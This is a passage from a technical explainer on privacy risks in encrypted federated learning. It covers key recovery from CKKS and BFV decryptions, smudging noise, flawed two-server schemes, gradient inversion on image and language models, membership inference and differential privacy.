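Changing keys often helps a little because the attacker must break each key separately, but it would not help much against a fast attack. Doubling $n$ requires little extra bandwidth from the hospitals and greatly increases their security against lattice reduction. It adds much less security against the quantum algorithm, which is a reason to consider plain LWE or a hybrid for data that must stay secret for decades.

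Noise that clients add to their updates before encryption remains after decryption. Unlike encryption, the protection it gives doesn't depend on how much computing power the attacker has. But in secure aggregation, each client often adds only a small share of the total noise, so the noise may protect the sum but not each client's own update.

### What metadata reveals

Semantic security does not hide a message's length, who sent it or when. Without breaking the encryption, a server can still record which clients took part in each round, how long they took to reply and how much data they sent.

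Participation alone can reveal information. If a group of clinics trains a model to recognise a rare disease, the server can infer that each clinic probably treats patients who have it. If it went from 50/50 to certain about this, the leakage would be 0.46 on the scale of Zhang and colleagues, even though the server had decrypted nothing.

The server may also learn how much data each client has. In the hospital example, it multiplies the encrypted weights by 1, 3 and 6, which reveals the relative sizes of the three data sets. Even if the hospitals do this multiplication themselves, the server can estimate the relative sizes by timing their replies, because a pass through 6,000 records takes about six times as long as a pass through 1,000 on the same hardware. Changes in these times from month to month may show how quickly a hospital is admitting patients.

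Some designs reveal more. When clients send only the weights that changed, the number of ciphertexts indicates how many weights changed. When the clients are phones, a record of when each one is available can show when its owner sleeps or charges it.

Clients can hide some of this by sending the same number of ciphertexts every time, replying at fixed intervals and weighting their own updates before encryption. Fixed intervals make every round longer, though, because they have to allow for the slowest client. Participation is harder to hide, because a server that repairs the sum after a client drops out has to know which client is missing.

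## Whether the server can see the decrypted average without learning the key

In many systems the clients decrypt the average and send it back to the server, or publish the finished model. The IND-CPA test doesn't cover this, because its attacker never sees a decryption. A server that holds the encrypted sum and sees the decrypted result may be able to calculate the key. That depends mainly on whether the clients remove the noise before sharing the result.

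### How an unrounded result exposes the key

In the two-client example, the server holds the summed ciphertext (17, 70) with 62, and the key is (3, 5). A client that decrypts it gets 49, divides by the scale of 10 and rounds 4.9 to 5. CKKS leaves out the rounding, so suppose the clients return 4.9. The server multiplies this by 10 and subtracts the resulting 49 from 62. If $x$ and $y$ are the two numbers in the key, it now knows that

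$$17x + 70y = 13 \pmod{97}$$

This equation contains no error. In the next round, the summed ciphertext is (4, 9) with 29, and the clients return 6.9. Since 29 − 69 = −40, which is 57 modulo 97,

$$4x + 9y = 57 \pmod{97}$$

Multiplying the first equation by 9 and the second by 70, then subtracting, leaves $67x = 7$, so $x = 3$ and $y = 5$. The server has the key and can decrypt every update it has stored.

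If the clients return the rounded values 5 and 7, the server gets 62 − 50 = 12 and 29 − 70 = −41, which is 56 modulo 97. Both numbers are off by the summed error, which is −1 each time, so elimination gives the wrong key (43, 41). The server has only noisy equations, which are hard to solve under the LWE assumption.

Li and Micciancio described this attack on CKKS in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021). The attacker does not need to know any client's update. The attack is easier with real parameters than in the example, because each decrypted ciphertext gives $n$ exact equations. If $q$ is a prime or a product of different primes, one decrypted ciphertext is usually enough to find the key. Clients can therefore expose the key even if they publish only the final average.

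Li and Micciancio tested the attack on the HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib libraries. They used $n = 65{,}536$ and a $q$ of about 350 bits, which should give well over 256-bit security. In most settings they recovered the key in all 100 runs. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, mostly to generate keys and encrypt. The attack failed only when the scaled numbers were so large that floating-point rounding hid the noise. Li and Micciancio proposed a lattice method for those cases but did not run it.

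They informed the developers in October 2020. Some libraries added countermeasures, and others warned users not to share decrypted results. *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020) discusses which applications the attack affects. In federated learning, the attack applies when decrypted averages reach a server that isn't supposed to have the key.

Returning results as 32-bit floating-point numbers is not a reliable defence. This format keeps about seven significant digits. With $\Delta = 2^{40}$ and weights stored directly in the coefficients, it usually hides the noise in a total close to 1, but it keeps every digit of a total smaller than about 0.000015. Each of these small totals gives the server one exact equation, and the server needs only $n$ equations, which it can collect over many rounds.

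### A test that includes decryption

CKKS does pass the IND-CPA test if Ring-LWE is hard. Li and Micciancio concluded that the test itself was too weak for approximate schemes, and they proposed IND-CPA-D:

1. A referee generates the keys, tosses a coin to choose $b = 0$ or $b = 1$, and starts an empty list.
2. The attacker can submit any pair of messages $(m_0, m_1)$. The referee encrypts $m_b$, gives the attacker the ciphertext and adds all three items to the list.
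3. The attacker can choose a computation and some entries on the list. The referee applies the computation to the ciphertexts, to the $m_0$ messages and to the $m_1$ messages, then adds the three results to the list and gives the attacker the new ciphertext.
4. The attacker can ask for the decryption of any entry. The referee decrypts the ciphertext if the entry's two messages are equal, and otherwise refuses.
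5. The attacker guesses $b$.

The attacker can repeat steps 2 to 4 in any order. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance.

Suppose the attacker submits the pairs (2, 1) and (3, 4). The referee encrypts either 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The total is 5 in both cases, so the attacker may see the decrypted sum, but it must not be able to tell which two weights produced it. Secure aggregation gives the same guarantee. The condition in step 4 rules out trivial wins, since decrypting a single weight would reveal $b$ immediately. The attacker also can't submit its own ciphertexts, so the test still models a passive observer.

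Li and Micciancio proved that IND-CPA-D is equivalent to IND-CPA for exact schemes. The attacker knows the messages and the computation, so it can work out every permitted decryption itself. CKKS is approximate, so the attacker might expect 5 and see 4.9, and the difference is information it could not have calculated.

Li and Micciancio also constructed artificial schemes that are secure for a chosen number of decryptions and completely insecure after one more. A security proof for 100 decrypted results therefore doesn't necessarily extend to the 101st.

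One countermeasure they suggest is to make CKKS exact by rounding. Clients could round their weights to multiples of $2^{-16}$ before encrypting and round the decrypted sum to the same multiples. Scaling by $\Delta = 2^{40}$ then puts neighbouring values $2^{24}$, about 17 million, apart. In the earlier example with $n = 2{,}048$, the noise from ten clients is at most 790,000, so rounding always removes it and CKKS works much like BFV.

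### Exact schemes whose decryption can fail

In 2024, two groups showed that BFV and other exact schemes can also expose their keys. Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) criticised Li and Micciancio for singling out CKKS. The equivalence proof is correct, but it assumes a negligible probability of decryption failure, which several widely used libraries did not guarantee.

Checri, Sirdey and colleagues explain in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* how failures reveal the noise. Suppose an encryption of zero from the two-client example has an error of 2. The attacker adds the ciphertext to itself and asks for the decryption. The sum has an error of 4, which rounds to a weight of 0, but adding a third copy raises the error to 6, which rounds to 1. Twice the error is less than 5 and three times the error is at least 5, so the error must be 2. Subtracting it leaves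 an exact equation in the key.

With real parameters, the attacker keeps doubling the ciphertext until decryption fails, then narrows down the exact number of copies that causes the failure. Checri and colleagues recovered a BFV key from SEAL in 80 seconds, using 664,000 decryptions at $n = 4{,}096$. Recovering a larger key from OpenFHE took 75 minutes and 6.6 million decryptions. The attack failed against HElib because HElib tracks an estimate of the noise and does not decrypt when the estimate is too high.

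A semi-honest server can't carry out this attack, because it adds each client's ciphertext only as often as the protocol says. If the clients also choose $q$ using the worst-case noise bound, as in the hospital example, decryption never fails. The server then learns nothing about the key from the rounded average that it couldn't learn from the ciphertexts and the average alone.

Choosing $q$ by typical noise instead of the worst case is riskier. With ten clients and $n = 2{,}048$, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 530. Allowing for six standard deviations makes $q$ about eight bits shorter, but roughly two coefficients in a billion will decrypt incorrectly. A million-weight model would have about two such failures in 1,000 rounds. The attack needs far more than that, but the extra eight bits are worth adding because they prevent these failures altogether. Liu, Wang and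 Fisch (2025) recommend a similar fix for bootstrapping, a noise-reducing step that averaging doesn't need, and note that making its failure probability negligible stops the existing attacks.

### Why threshold decryption needs smudging noise

In threshold encryption, where each client holds a share of the key, the parties add up their partial decryptions before rounding, so whoever does the adding sees the noise even with BFV. In the split-key version of the two-client example, the partial decryptions were 93 and 17, which add up to 13 modulo 97. This again gives the server the equation $17x + 70y = 13$.

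Threshold systems also have more potential attackers. In a shared-key system, only the server can gain from an attack, because the clients already have the key. When the key is split, clients can gain too, because none of them is supposed to know the whole key but each takes part in decryption and sees the results. Checri and colleagues therefore conclude that threshold systems must either use an IND-CPA-D secure scheme or add a countermeasure.

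The usual countermeasure is for each client to add smudging noise to its partial decryption, but a small amount is not enough. Checri and colleagues tested the library Lattigo with five clients and smudging noise at the default standard deviation of 3.2. The attack took 18 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for a single key without smudging. A slower version still worked at a standard deviation of $2^{30}$, a value that appears in the library's examples.

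Averaging explains why the noise has to be so large. Suppose the noise inside the ciphertext has size $E$ and the smudging noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker who sees $N$ decryptions of the same ciphertext can average them, which shrinks the smudging noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The original noise becomes visible when $N$ reaches about $(\sigma/E)^2$. For this to take $2^\lambda$ decryptions, where $\lambda$ is the security level in bits, the clients need

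$$\sigma = 2^{\lambda/2} E$$

This matches the rule Checri and colleagues recommend. At $\lambda = 128$, the smudging noise is $2^{64}$ (about 18 quintillion) times as large as the noise it hides. Every two additional bits of security add one bit to the noise and therefore to $q$. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, by Li, Micciancio and colleagues, uses differential privacy to convert any approximate scheme that is IND-CPA secure into one that is IND-CPA-D secure.

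With 32 clients and $n = 8{,}192$, smudging raises the bound on the noise in a threshold sum from about $2^{28}$ to about $2^{97}$. BFV with a 20-bit $t$ then needs a $q$ of about 120 bits instead of 50. A 120-bit $q$ is too large for $n = 4{,}096$ at 128-bit security, so the clients also need longer polynomials.

In CKKS, the smudging noise stays in the result. If the clients kept $\Delta = 2^{40}$, the error in each total could be as large as $2^{57}$, which would make the model useless. Checri and colleagues argue that this makes CKKS much less attractive for threshold use. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues (2024) disagree in the case of averaging, because clients can restore the precision with a larger scale. Keeping 20 bits of precision takes a scale of about $2^{118}$, which makes $q$ about 120 bits, the same as for BFV.

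### Fixing the computation in advance

IND-CPA-D lets the attacker choose any computation that the parameters support. Smudging noise must therefore hide the largest noise that any of them could produce, even if the application only ever adds one ciphertext from each client. In 2024, Alexandru, Micciancio and others argued that this requirement often makes the parameters impractically large. They proposed an application-aware version of the test, in which the designer specifies the permitted computation in advance and the guarantee covers only that computation.

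Morona-Mínguez and colleagues adopt this version, which fixes the permitted computation, for federated averaging. It does not cover the attack of Checri and colleagues, because adding one ciphertext to itself thousands of times is not a permitted computation. Fixing the computation reduces the noise that the factor of $2^{64}$ multiplies, but does not reduce the factor itself.

Black Alps' *The pitfalls of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), a conference talk summary, describes researchers as divided over how to achieve IND-CPA-D in practice. The main weakness of the application-aware approach is that a ciphertext doesn't show how it was computed. Clients who receive a supposed sum can't tell whether it is really 1,000 copies of one update. HElib's noise estimate doesn't solve this, because the server does the additions and could report a false estimate.

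Relaxing the test does not weaken it against a semi-honest server, which by definition performs the specified computation. If the server might cheat, clients need a way to check the sum or a protocol that prevents the server from influencing what they decrypt.

### Cancelling the noise at decryption

Smudging noise has to be huge because nobody knows the exact noise it must hide. In the protocol that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues published in September 2026, each client stores the error it added during encryption and cancels it during decryption. This wouldn't work with a joint public key, because the noise would depend on the public key's error, which no client knows.

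The protocol builds on the earlier design with shares of zero. With signs chosen to match the two-client example, it works as follows:

1. Setup. Client $i$ draws a secret key $s_i$ with coefficients −1, 0 and 1. The clients also generate their shares of zero, $r_i$, as before.
2. Encryption. The clients derive the same random polynomial $a$ from a shared seed, with a new $a$ for every ciphertext. Client $i$ draws a small error $e_i$, stores it and sends

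$$c_i = a(s_i + r_i) + e_i + \Delta m_i$$

3. Addition. The server adds up the $c_i$. The shares of zero cancel, leaving

$$c = a\sum_i s_i + \sum_i e_i + \Delta \sum_i m_i$$

4. Partial decryption. Client $i$ draws a fresh error $f_i$ of the same typical size as $e_i$ and releases

$$h_i = a s_i + e_i - f_i$$

5. Combination. One client, or the server if it is meant to see the result, subtracts all the $h_i$ from $c$ and gets

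$$c - \sum_i h_i = \Delta \sum_i m_i + \sum_i f_i$$

BFV then rounds this result, and CKKS divides it by $\Delta$. The original errors are gone, and the fresh ones that replace them are no larger. Here is the protocol with $q = 97$, a scale of 10 and $a = (10, 20)$. The keys are (3, 5) and (8, 4), and the shares of zero are (30, 71) and (67, 26):

| | $\langle a, s_i \rangle$ | $\langle a, r_i \rangle$ | $e_i$ | $f_i$ | Weight | $c_i$ | $h_i$ |
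|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 33 | 71 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 32 |
| Client 2 | 63 | 26 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Sum | 96 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 5 | 48 | 92 |

The server computes 48 − 92 = −44, which is 53 modulo 97 and rounds to a total weight of 5. The same subtraction with client 1's numbers alone gives 28 − 32 = −4, or 93 modulo 97. That would be a weight of 9.3, which is not client 1's real weight because the client's share of zero is still mixed in.

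The security argument looks at both numbers that a client sends. The released $h_i$ is a Ring-LWE sample with key $s_i$, hidden by the error $e_i$. The difference

$$c_i - h_i = a r_i + f_i + \Delta m_i$$

is an encryption of the update with key $r_i$, hidden by the error $f_i$. If Ring-LWE is hard, both look random to anyone who doesn't know the client's keys.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove this by simulation. They assume that the server colludes with all clients but one, or with any smaller group. A simulator receives only the colluding clients' updates and the total. It replaces the honest clients' ciphertexts and partial decryptions with random polynomials, except for one partial decryption, which it chooses so that decryption gives the correct total. If the colluders could distinguish this simulation from the real protocol, they could solve Ring-LWE. The colluders therefore learn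 nothing beyond what their own updates and the total imply. If only one client is honest, however, they can work out its update.

The proof bounds the colluders' advantage in one round by

$$6K \lceil M/n \rceil\, \epsilon$$

where $K$ is the number of clients, $M$ is the number of weights and $\epsilon$ is the best possible advantage against a single Ring-LWE sample. For 32 clients, 16.4 million weights and $n = 2{,}048$, the multiplier is about 1.5 million, so in the worst case the proof loses about 21 bits of security per round.

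A client must not release $h_i$ more than once for the same ciphertext. If it released $h_i$ repeatedly with fresh errors, the server could average the errors out and get $a r_i + \Delta m_i$ without any noise. Clients can compute $h_i$ in advance because, as in the earlier design, it doesn't depend on anything the server sends.

With 32 clients, the noise in the result is at most 614, compared with about $2^{97}$ in the threshold version. The earlier comparison with threshold encryption was for BFV. With CKKS, the total computing time to encrypt, add and jointly decrypt 16.4 million weights fell from 53.0 to 6.4 seconds.

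The savings in ciphertext size shrink as precision rises. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues estimate that threshold ciphertexts are 13 to 16 times as large at 5 bits of precision, about 8 times at 20 bits and 3.3 times at 128 bits. The measured ratio for BFV at about 20 bits was 5.7, lower than the estimate, which leaves out a term that matters for BFV.

### Choosing between CKKS and BFV

That term appears in the minimum sizes of $q$. If $B'$ is the largest possible noise in the result and the total has been scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the two schemes need

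$$q_{\mathrm{BFV}} > 2tB' + t^2, \qquad q_{\mathrm{CKKS}} > 2B'(P + 1)$$

where $P$ is the precision of CKKS, so that $P = 2^{20}$ means 20 bits. When $t$ and $P$ are equal, the main difference is $t^2$. It becomes important once $t$ exceeds about $2B'$. In the threshold version, $B'$ is so large that this hardly ever happens, and the two schemes need about the same $q$. In the 2026 protocol with 32 clients, it happens at about 10 bits of precision:

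| $q$ | BFV precision | CKKS precision |
|---|---|---|
| 42 bits | 21 bits | 30 bits |
| 92 bits | 46 bits | 80 bits |

CKKS is therefore more compact at high precision. But the $t^2$ term comes from rounding $q/t$ to a whole number, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues note that a small change to BFV's decryption would remove most of the difference. BFV is faster when $q$ is large. At 92 bits, joint decryption took 2.1 seconds per client with BFV and 13.2 seconds with CKKS, mainly because the CKKS software had to handle numbers too long for a single machine word.

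In the 2026 protocol, the noise left in a CKKS result no longer puts the key at risk, because it is unrelated to the noise in the ciphertexts. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues suggest that this remaining noise might even give the training data some protection. At 30 bits of precision, however, it is at most about a billionth of the largest possible total, far too small to hide one patient's effect on the model.

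## What a server with the key can reconstruct

When the server has the decryption key, encryption protects client updates only from eavesdroppers. The server can then learn whatever it could from unencrypted updates, which depends on how much those updates reveal and whether clients added noise before encrypting.

### How a server comes to hold the key

A setup error can give the server the decryption key. In *A Privacy-Centric Approach*, a trusted dealer generates all the keys and gives the decryption key to the clients. The server gets only an encrypted symmetric key and an evaluation key for computing on ciphertexts. If the dealer sent the server the wrong file, or if the server's operator ran the dealer and kept a copy, the server could read everything. A colluding client can also pass on a shared key, and a server that sees unrounded CKKS results may be able to calculate the key from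 them.

Other designs give the server the key on purpose. A company may want to hide its model from the clients who train it, so it encrypts the weights under its own key. The clients then have to train on weights they can't read. This is feasible for a linear model, which predicts $\langle w, x \rangle$ for a record $x$ with true value $y$. The gradient of half the squared error is

$$(\langle w, x \rangle - y)\,x$$

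The client knows $x$ and $y$, so it can compute the encrypted gradient just by adding encrypted weights and multiplying them by known numbers. It sends the result to the server, which decrypts it. Deep networks also require multiplying ciphertexts together, which is much slower.

This arrangement protects the company's model but not the clients' data. Suppose a client's record is (3, 5), the prediction is 2 too high, and the model has an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. The server decrypts gradients of 6 and 10 for the weights and 2 for the intercept. It can then divide 6 and 10 by 2 to recover the record.

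A third kind of design leaves decryption to a second server, usually to screen out harmful updates. *AntidoteFL*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, gives decryption rights to edge servers, which sit close to the clients, and chooses these servers at random to limit the risk of a leaked key. A second server can sometimes read the updates without colluding with the first.

### How PEFL exposed every gradient

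PEFL, a system from 2021, uses two servers to detect poisoned gradients. Clients encrypt their gradients with the second server's public key and send them to the first server. The first server can't decrypt them, so it masks them with random numbers and sends them to the second server, which decrypts and compares the masked values. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes PEFL's encryption as linear homomorphic encryption, the kind that supports addition.

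Schneider, Suresh and Yalame (2024), in *Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"*, showed that the second server can recover every client's full gradient. The attack doesn't break the encryption. It uses the fact that the first server repeats its random numbers:

1. To find the median for each weight, the first server adds the same number to every client's value.
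2. To measure how closely a client's gradient follows the medians, it multiplies all the client's values by one number, $p$.
3. To combine the gradients, it adds another number, $s$, to all the client's values.

Suppose two entries of a client's gradient are 2 and 5, with $p = 7$ and $s = 4$. The second server sees 14 and 35 in step 2, then 6 and 9 in step 3. The first pair differs by 21 and the second by 3, so $p = 21/3 = 7$, and dividing 14 and 35 by 7 gives the original values.

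Using a different random number each time would prevent this but would also make the medians and correlations wrong. The second server can also attack more easily by registering as a client. It knows its own gradient, so it can subtract that gradient from the disguised version in step 1 and learn the number added to every other client's gradient.

Schneider and colleagues first published their critique of PEFL in 2023. By September 2024, PEFL had 206 citations, and Schneider and colleagues listed several later papers that repeated its errors or adopted its methods.

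Wu and colleagues found a similar flaw in ShieldFL, which splits a Paillier key between two servers. When ShieldFL compares two gradients, it adds the same random numbers to both before the second server decrypts them. That server can subtract one result from the other, which cancels the random numbers and leaves the exact difference between the gradients. Splitting the key therefore doesn't protect updates if the protocol decrypts them without masking them well.

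### Gradient inversion as an optimisation problem

A server that can read a client's gradient $g^*$ still has to work backwards to the data. It knows the model's weights, so it can calculate the gradient that any guessed input would produce. Gradient inversion looks for the input $x$ and label $y$ whose gradient is closest to the real one:

$$\min_{x,\,y}\; d\big(\nabla \ell(w; x, y),\; g^*\big)$$

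where $d$ is a measure of distance. The server starts with random noise, calculates its gradient, adjusts the noise to bring the two gradients closer together, and repeats this thousands of times. For text, it adjusts embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words inside the model. As *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes, it then matches each result to an embedding in the model's vocabulary.

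Zhu and colleagues introduced the method in 2019. Their public code attacked simple image networks such as LeNet, according to Valadi and colleagues. Enthoven and Al-Ars wrote in 2020 that the method worked only when a client had little local data.

Many different inputs can produce nearly the same gradient, so attackers also use prior knowledge of what the data should look like. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues added a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images. A generative model trained on similar images is a stronger prior, but the attacker needs such images to train it.

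Some prior knowledge comes from the update itself. Many image models contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale values using the average of the current batch. Clients often share a running average that combines 90% of the server's previous value with 10% of the batch's. If the server sends 2.0 and receives 2.3, the batch average was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. Valadi and colleagues used these exact averages to improve their reconstructions.

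### What the server can recover from images

Valadi and colleagues attacked five modern image models in their standard form, using 224 by 224 pixel photographs. They gave the attacker the correct labels and had the client take one gradient step on a single image. Only Swin-T produced a partly recognisable reconstruction, and adding a second image to the batch reduced it to near noise. Three object-detection models also resisted the attack when trained in the usual way.

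Small changes to a network's design greatly affected how well images could be reconstructed. Swin-T and its successor SwinV2-T both became easy to attack when adapted to 32-by-32-pixel images. In ResNet-18, an older network, the order of the layers determined whether the reconstructed images were recognisable.

These results are encouraging for clients with modern image models, but Valadi and colleagues tested only one target image per setting and excluded learned priors. They also warn that common medical-imaging setups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

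Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi could recover large batches exactly, because they attacked a different kind of network and calculated the images directly instead of searching by trial and error. The first layer of their network connects every pixel to 1,000 neurons, and a neuron contributes to the gradient only for images that activate it. If only one image activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradients by its intercept gradient gives the image, as in the linear example above. The server then calculates that image's contribution to every other neuron's gradients and subtracts it. If the image shared a neuron with just one other image, the server can now recover the other image in the same way, and it repeats these steps to recover more.

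The table shows the share of records that a semi-honest server recovered from one gradient. The last row uses motion data from phones instead of images.

| Data | Batch of 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% | 0.7% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| HARUS motion data | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% | 2.0% |

The attack needs this type of first layer and a client that takes only one gradient step. The server recovers unusual images first because they activate neurons that few other images activate. In medical data, this could put patients with rare conditions most at risk.

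Clients in federated averaging usually take several training steps before sending an update, which makes reconstructing their data from the update harder but not always impossible. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested attacks on clients that each trained a vision transformer with LoRA on 16 small images for two to eight steps. One attack used a generative model and extra cues about the position of image features, and it improved as the number of steps rose.

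The risk can affect whether a project goes ahead. In Sweden, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended after the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the weights might expose private information. That model used tables of patient data, so little can be inferred about it from the results for modern image models.

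### What the server can recover from text

Language models leak text partly because the gradient for one set of attention weights is a matrix product $Z^\top G$, in which each row of $Z$ is the embedding of a token (a word or part of a word) in the batch. Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the tokens' embeddings. If the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has dimensions, these sums span only part of the embedding space. The server can then rule out most of the vocabulary, because most embeddings lie outside that part.

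This test becomes less useful as batches grow. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so 16 sentences of 50 tokens can fill the whole space. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) get further by examining separate parts of the attention layer. They build candidate sentences from the remaining words and select a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. They reconstructed some film reviews almost word for word from batches of eight, and recovered meaningful text from batches of 128.

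*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) attacks recent Gemma models by gradually moving embeddings towards the space the gradient reveals. This works better on noisy gradients than a yes-or-no test for each word. On a 4-billion-weight model, the word-overlap score between the original and reconstructed text stayed above 70% even when the gradients had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. On a model that reads whole sentences at once, the score was 60% for batches of 16.

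Sending fewer weights doesn't reliably protect the training data. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered 98–100% of tokens from LoRA updates with batches of 8 and 42–52% with batches of 64.

Older attacks depended more on favourable conditions. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) notes that LAMP relied on knowing the exact length of each sentence and on clients turning off dropout, the random disabling of parts of a model during training.

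### When $C_1$ is large or small

For a server with the key, leakage equals $C_1$ in the no-free-lunch theorem. For a yes-or-no fact about a patient that the server initially considers 50% likely to be true, $C_1$ lies between 0 and 0.46. It is close to 0 if the update barely depends on that patient, and close to 0.46 if the server can reconstruct the patient's record, for example from one gradient step on 64 motion-data records in the vulnerable network above.

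For a client's whole data set, $C_1$ is nearly always large. If all possible data sets are equally likely at first and the update rules out all but one in 1,000, $C_1$ is 0.830, close to its maximum of 0.833. An accurate average age for a hospital's patients could rule out that large a share without exposing any individual. $C_1$ therefore can't be used to distinguish a harmless summary from a complete set of reconstructed records.

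A failed attack doesn't prove that $C_1$ is small, because the definition of $C_1$ puts no limit on computing power. An update with millions of weights may determine a small batch of images exactly, even if nobody knows how to recover them. For practical decisions, the results of attacks on similar models are more useful than $C_1$.

### One client's update compared with an average

Averaging makes reconstruction harder, just as a larger batch does. If 16 clients each take one gradient step on 64 photographs, the average of their gradients equals the gradient of a single batch of 1,024. In the test by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, the share of photographs recovered would fall from 99.7% to 0.7%, or about seven of the 1,024. The server also wouldn't know which client they came from. If it has a key that decrypts individual updates, it can attack each client's update separately.

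An average can still reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) describes how a membership-inference attacker can simulate federated learning on similar data, learn how including a record changes the updates, and look for that change in real updates. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi cite a 2024 result by Ngo and colleagues that secure aggregation alone does not prevent membership inference.

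A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the server knows what gradient a patient's record would produce and checks whether the sum of $N$ gradients contains it. If gradients from different patients were unrelated and similar in size, the match would stand out from the background by

$$\sqrt{d/N}$$

standard deviations, where $d$ is the number of weights. With a million weights and 10,000 patients this is 10, so the server would almost never be wrong.

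Real gradients resemble one another, so the effective value of $d$ is much smaller. If that value were 10,000, the match would stand out by only one standard deviation. The server would correctly judge whether a person was in the data about 69% of the time, assuming half of the people it tested were. If it could combine 16 rounds with unrelated backgrounds, this would rise to about 98%.

False positives limit the usefulness of such attacks in practice. If 1% of the people tested were in the data, only 2% of those flagged by the 69% test would be members. Brännvall, Linge and Östman, in *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning for health data*, report that published attacks on finished models have high false-positive rates and work best on overfitted models, which fit their training data too closely.

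### Differential privacy

Noise that clients add before encrypting still protects their data from a server with the key. The usual measure of this protection is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, which adds a second number, $\delta$, to the definition given earlier. It requires of a randomised procedure $A$ that, for any two data sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in at most one record, and any set of outputs $S$,

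$$\Pr[A(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_2) \in S] + \delta$$

The small number $\delta$ allows for rare outcomes that exceed the $e^\varepsilon$ limit. With $\delta = 0$, a server that starts with a 50% estimate that a patient is in the data can raise it to at most 73% if $\varepsilon = 1$, or at most 99.97% if $\varepsilon = 8$.

To achieve this, clients first clip each record's gradient, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit $C$. No single record can then change the sum by more than $C$. For $\varepsilon$ up to 1, it is enough to add bell-curve noise to each entry of the sum with standard deviation

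$$\sigma = \frac{C}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

For $C = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this is about 4.8. If a hospital averages the gradients of 1,000 patients, the noise in each entry is 0.0048. The average gradient has a length of at most 1, so in a model with a million weights its typical entry is at most 0.001, about a fifth of the noise. With 100,000 patients, the noise falls to 0.000048, about a twentieth of 0.001. These figures are for one training step. Keeping the same total $\varepsilon$ over 100 steps requires roughly ten times as much noise in each step.

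Differential privacy therefore reduces usefulness most for small data sets and large models. Brännvall and colleagues tested it on standard machine-learning models for possible use in Swedish healthcare. They concluded that its strictest form may greatly reduce a model's usefulness, while homomorphic encryption preserved it. Their results for differential privacy were less conclusive than those for homomorphic encryption.

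Clients can each add less noise if the server sees only the sum of their updates. With 100 clients, each adds a tenth of the noise it would need to protect its own update. If the server can decrypt individual updates, however, only that tenth protects each one, and each client's $\varepsilon$ rises from 1 to roughly 10. Clients who don't trust the server to remain without the key need to add the full amount themselves.

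### Whether CKKS noise protects the data

The formula for differential privacy can also test the suggestion by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues that leftover CKKS noise helps to protect the training data.

With ten clients of 1,000 patients each and the same $C$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, the average over all 10,000 patients needs noise of about 0.00048 per entry. With a shared key, $n = 2{,}048$ and $\Delta = 2^{40}$, the CKKS noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 530 before scaling. Dividing by $2^{40}$ and by the ten clients gives about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, which is about ten million times too small.

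In threshold CKKS with 20 bits of precision, the remaining error is at most about a millionth of the largest possible weight, which is still around 500 times too small.

In the shared-key example, clients could raise the encryption noise to the required size by lowering the scale to about $2^{17}$. But this would harm accuracy as much as deliberately adding the same amount of noise. Clients would also still have to clip their gradients, because no fixed amount of noise guarantees privacy without a limit on each patient's influence.
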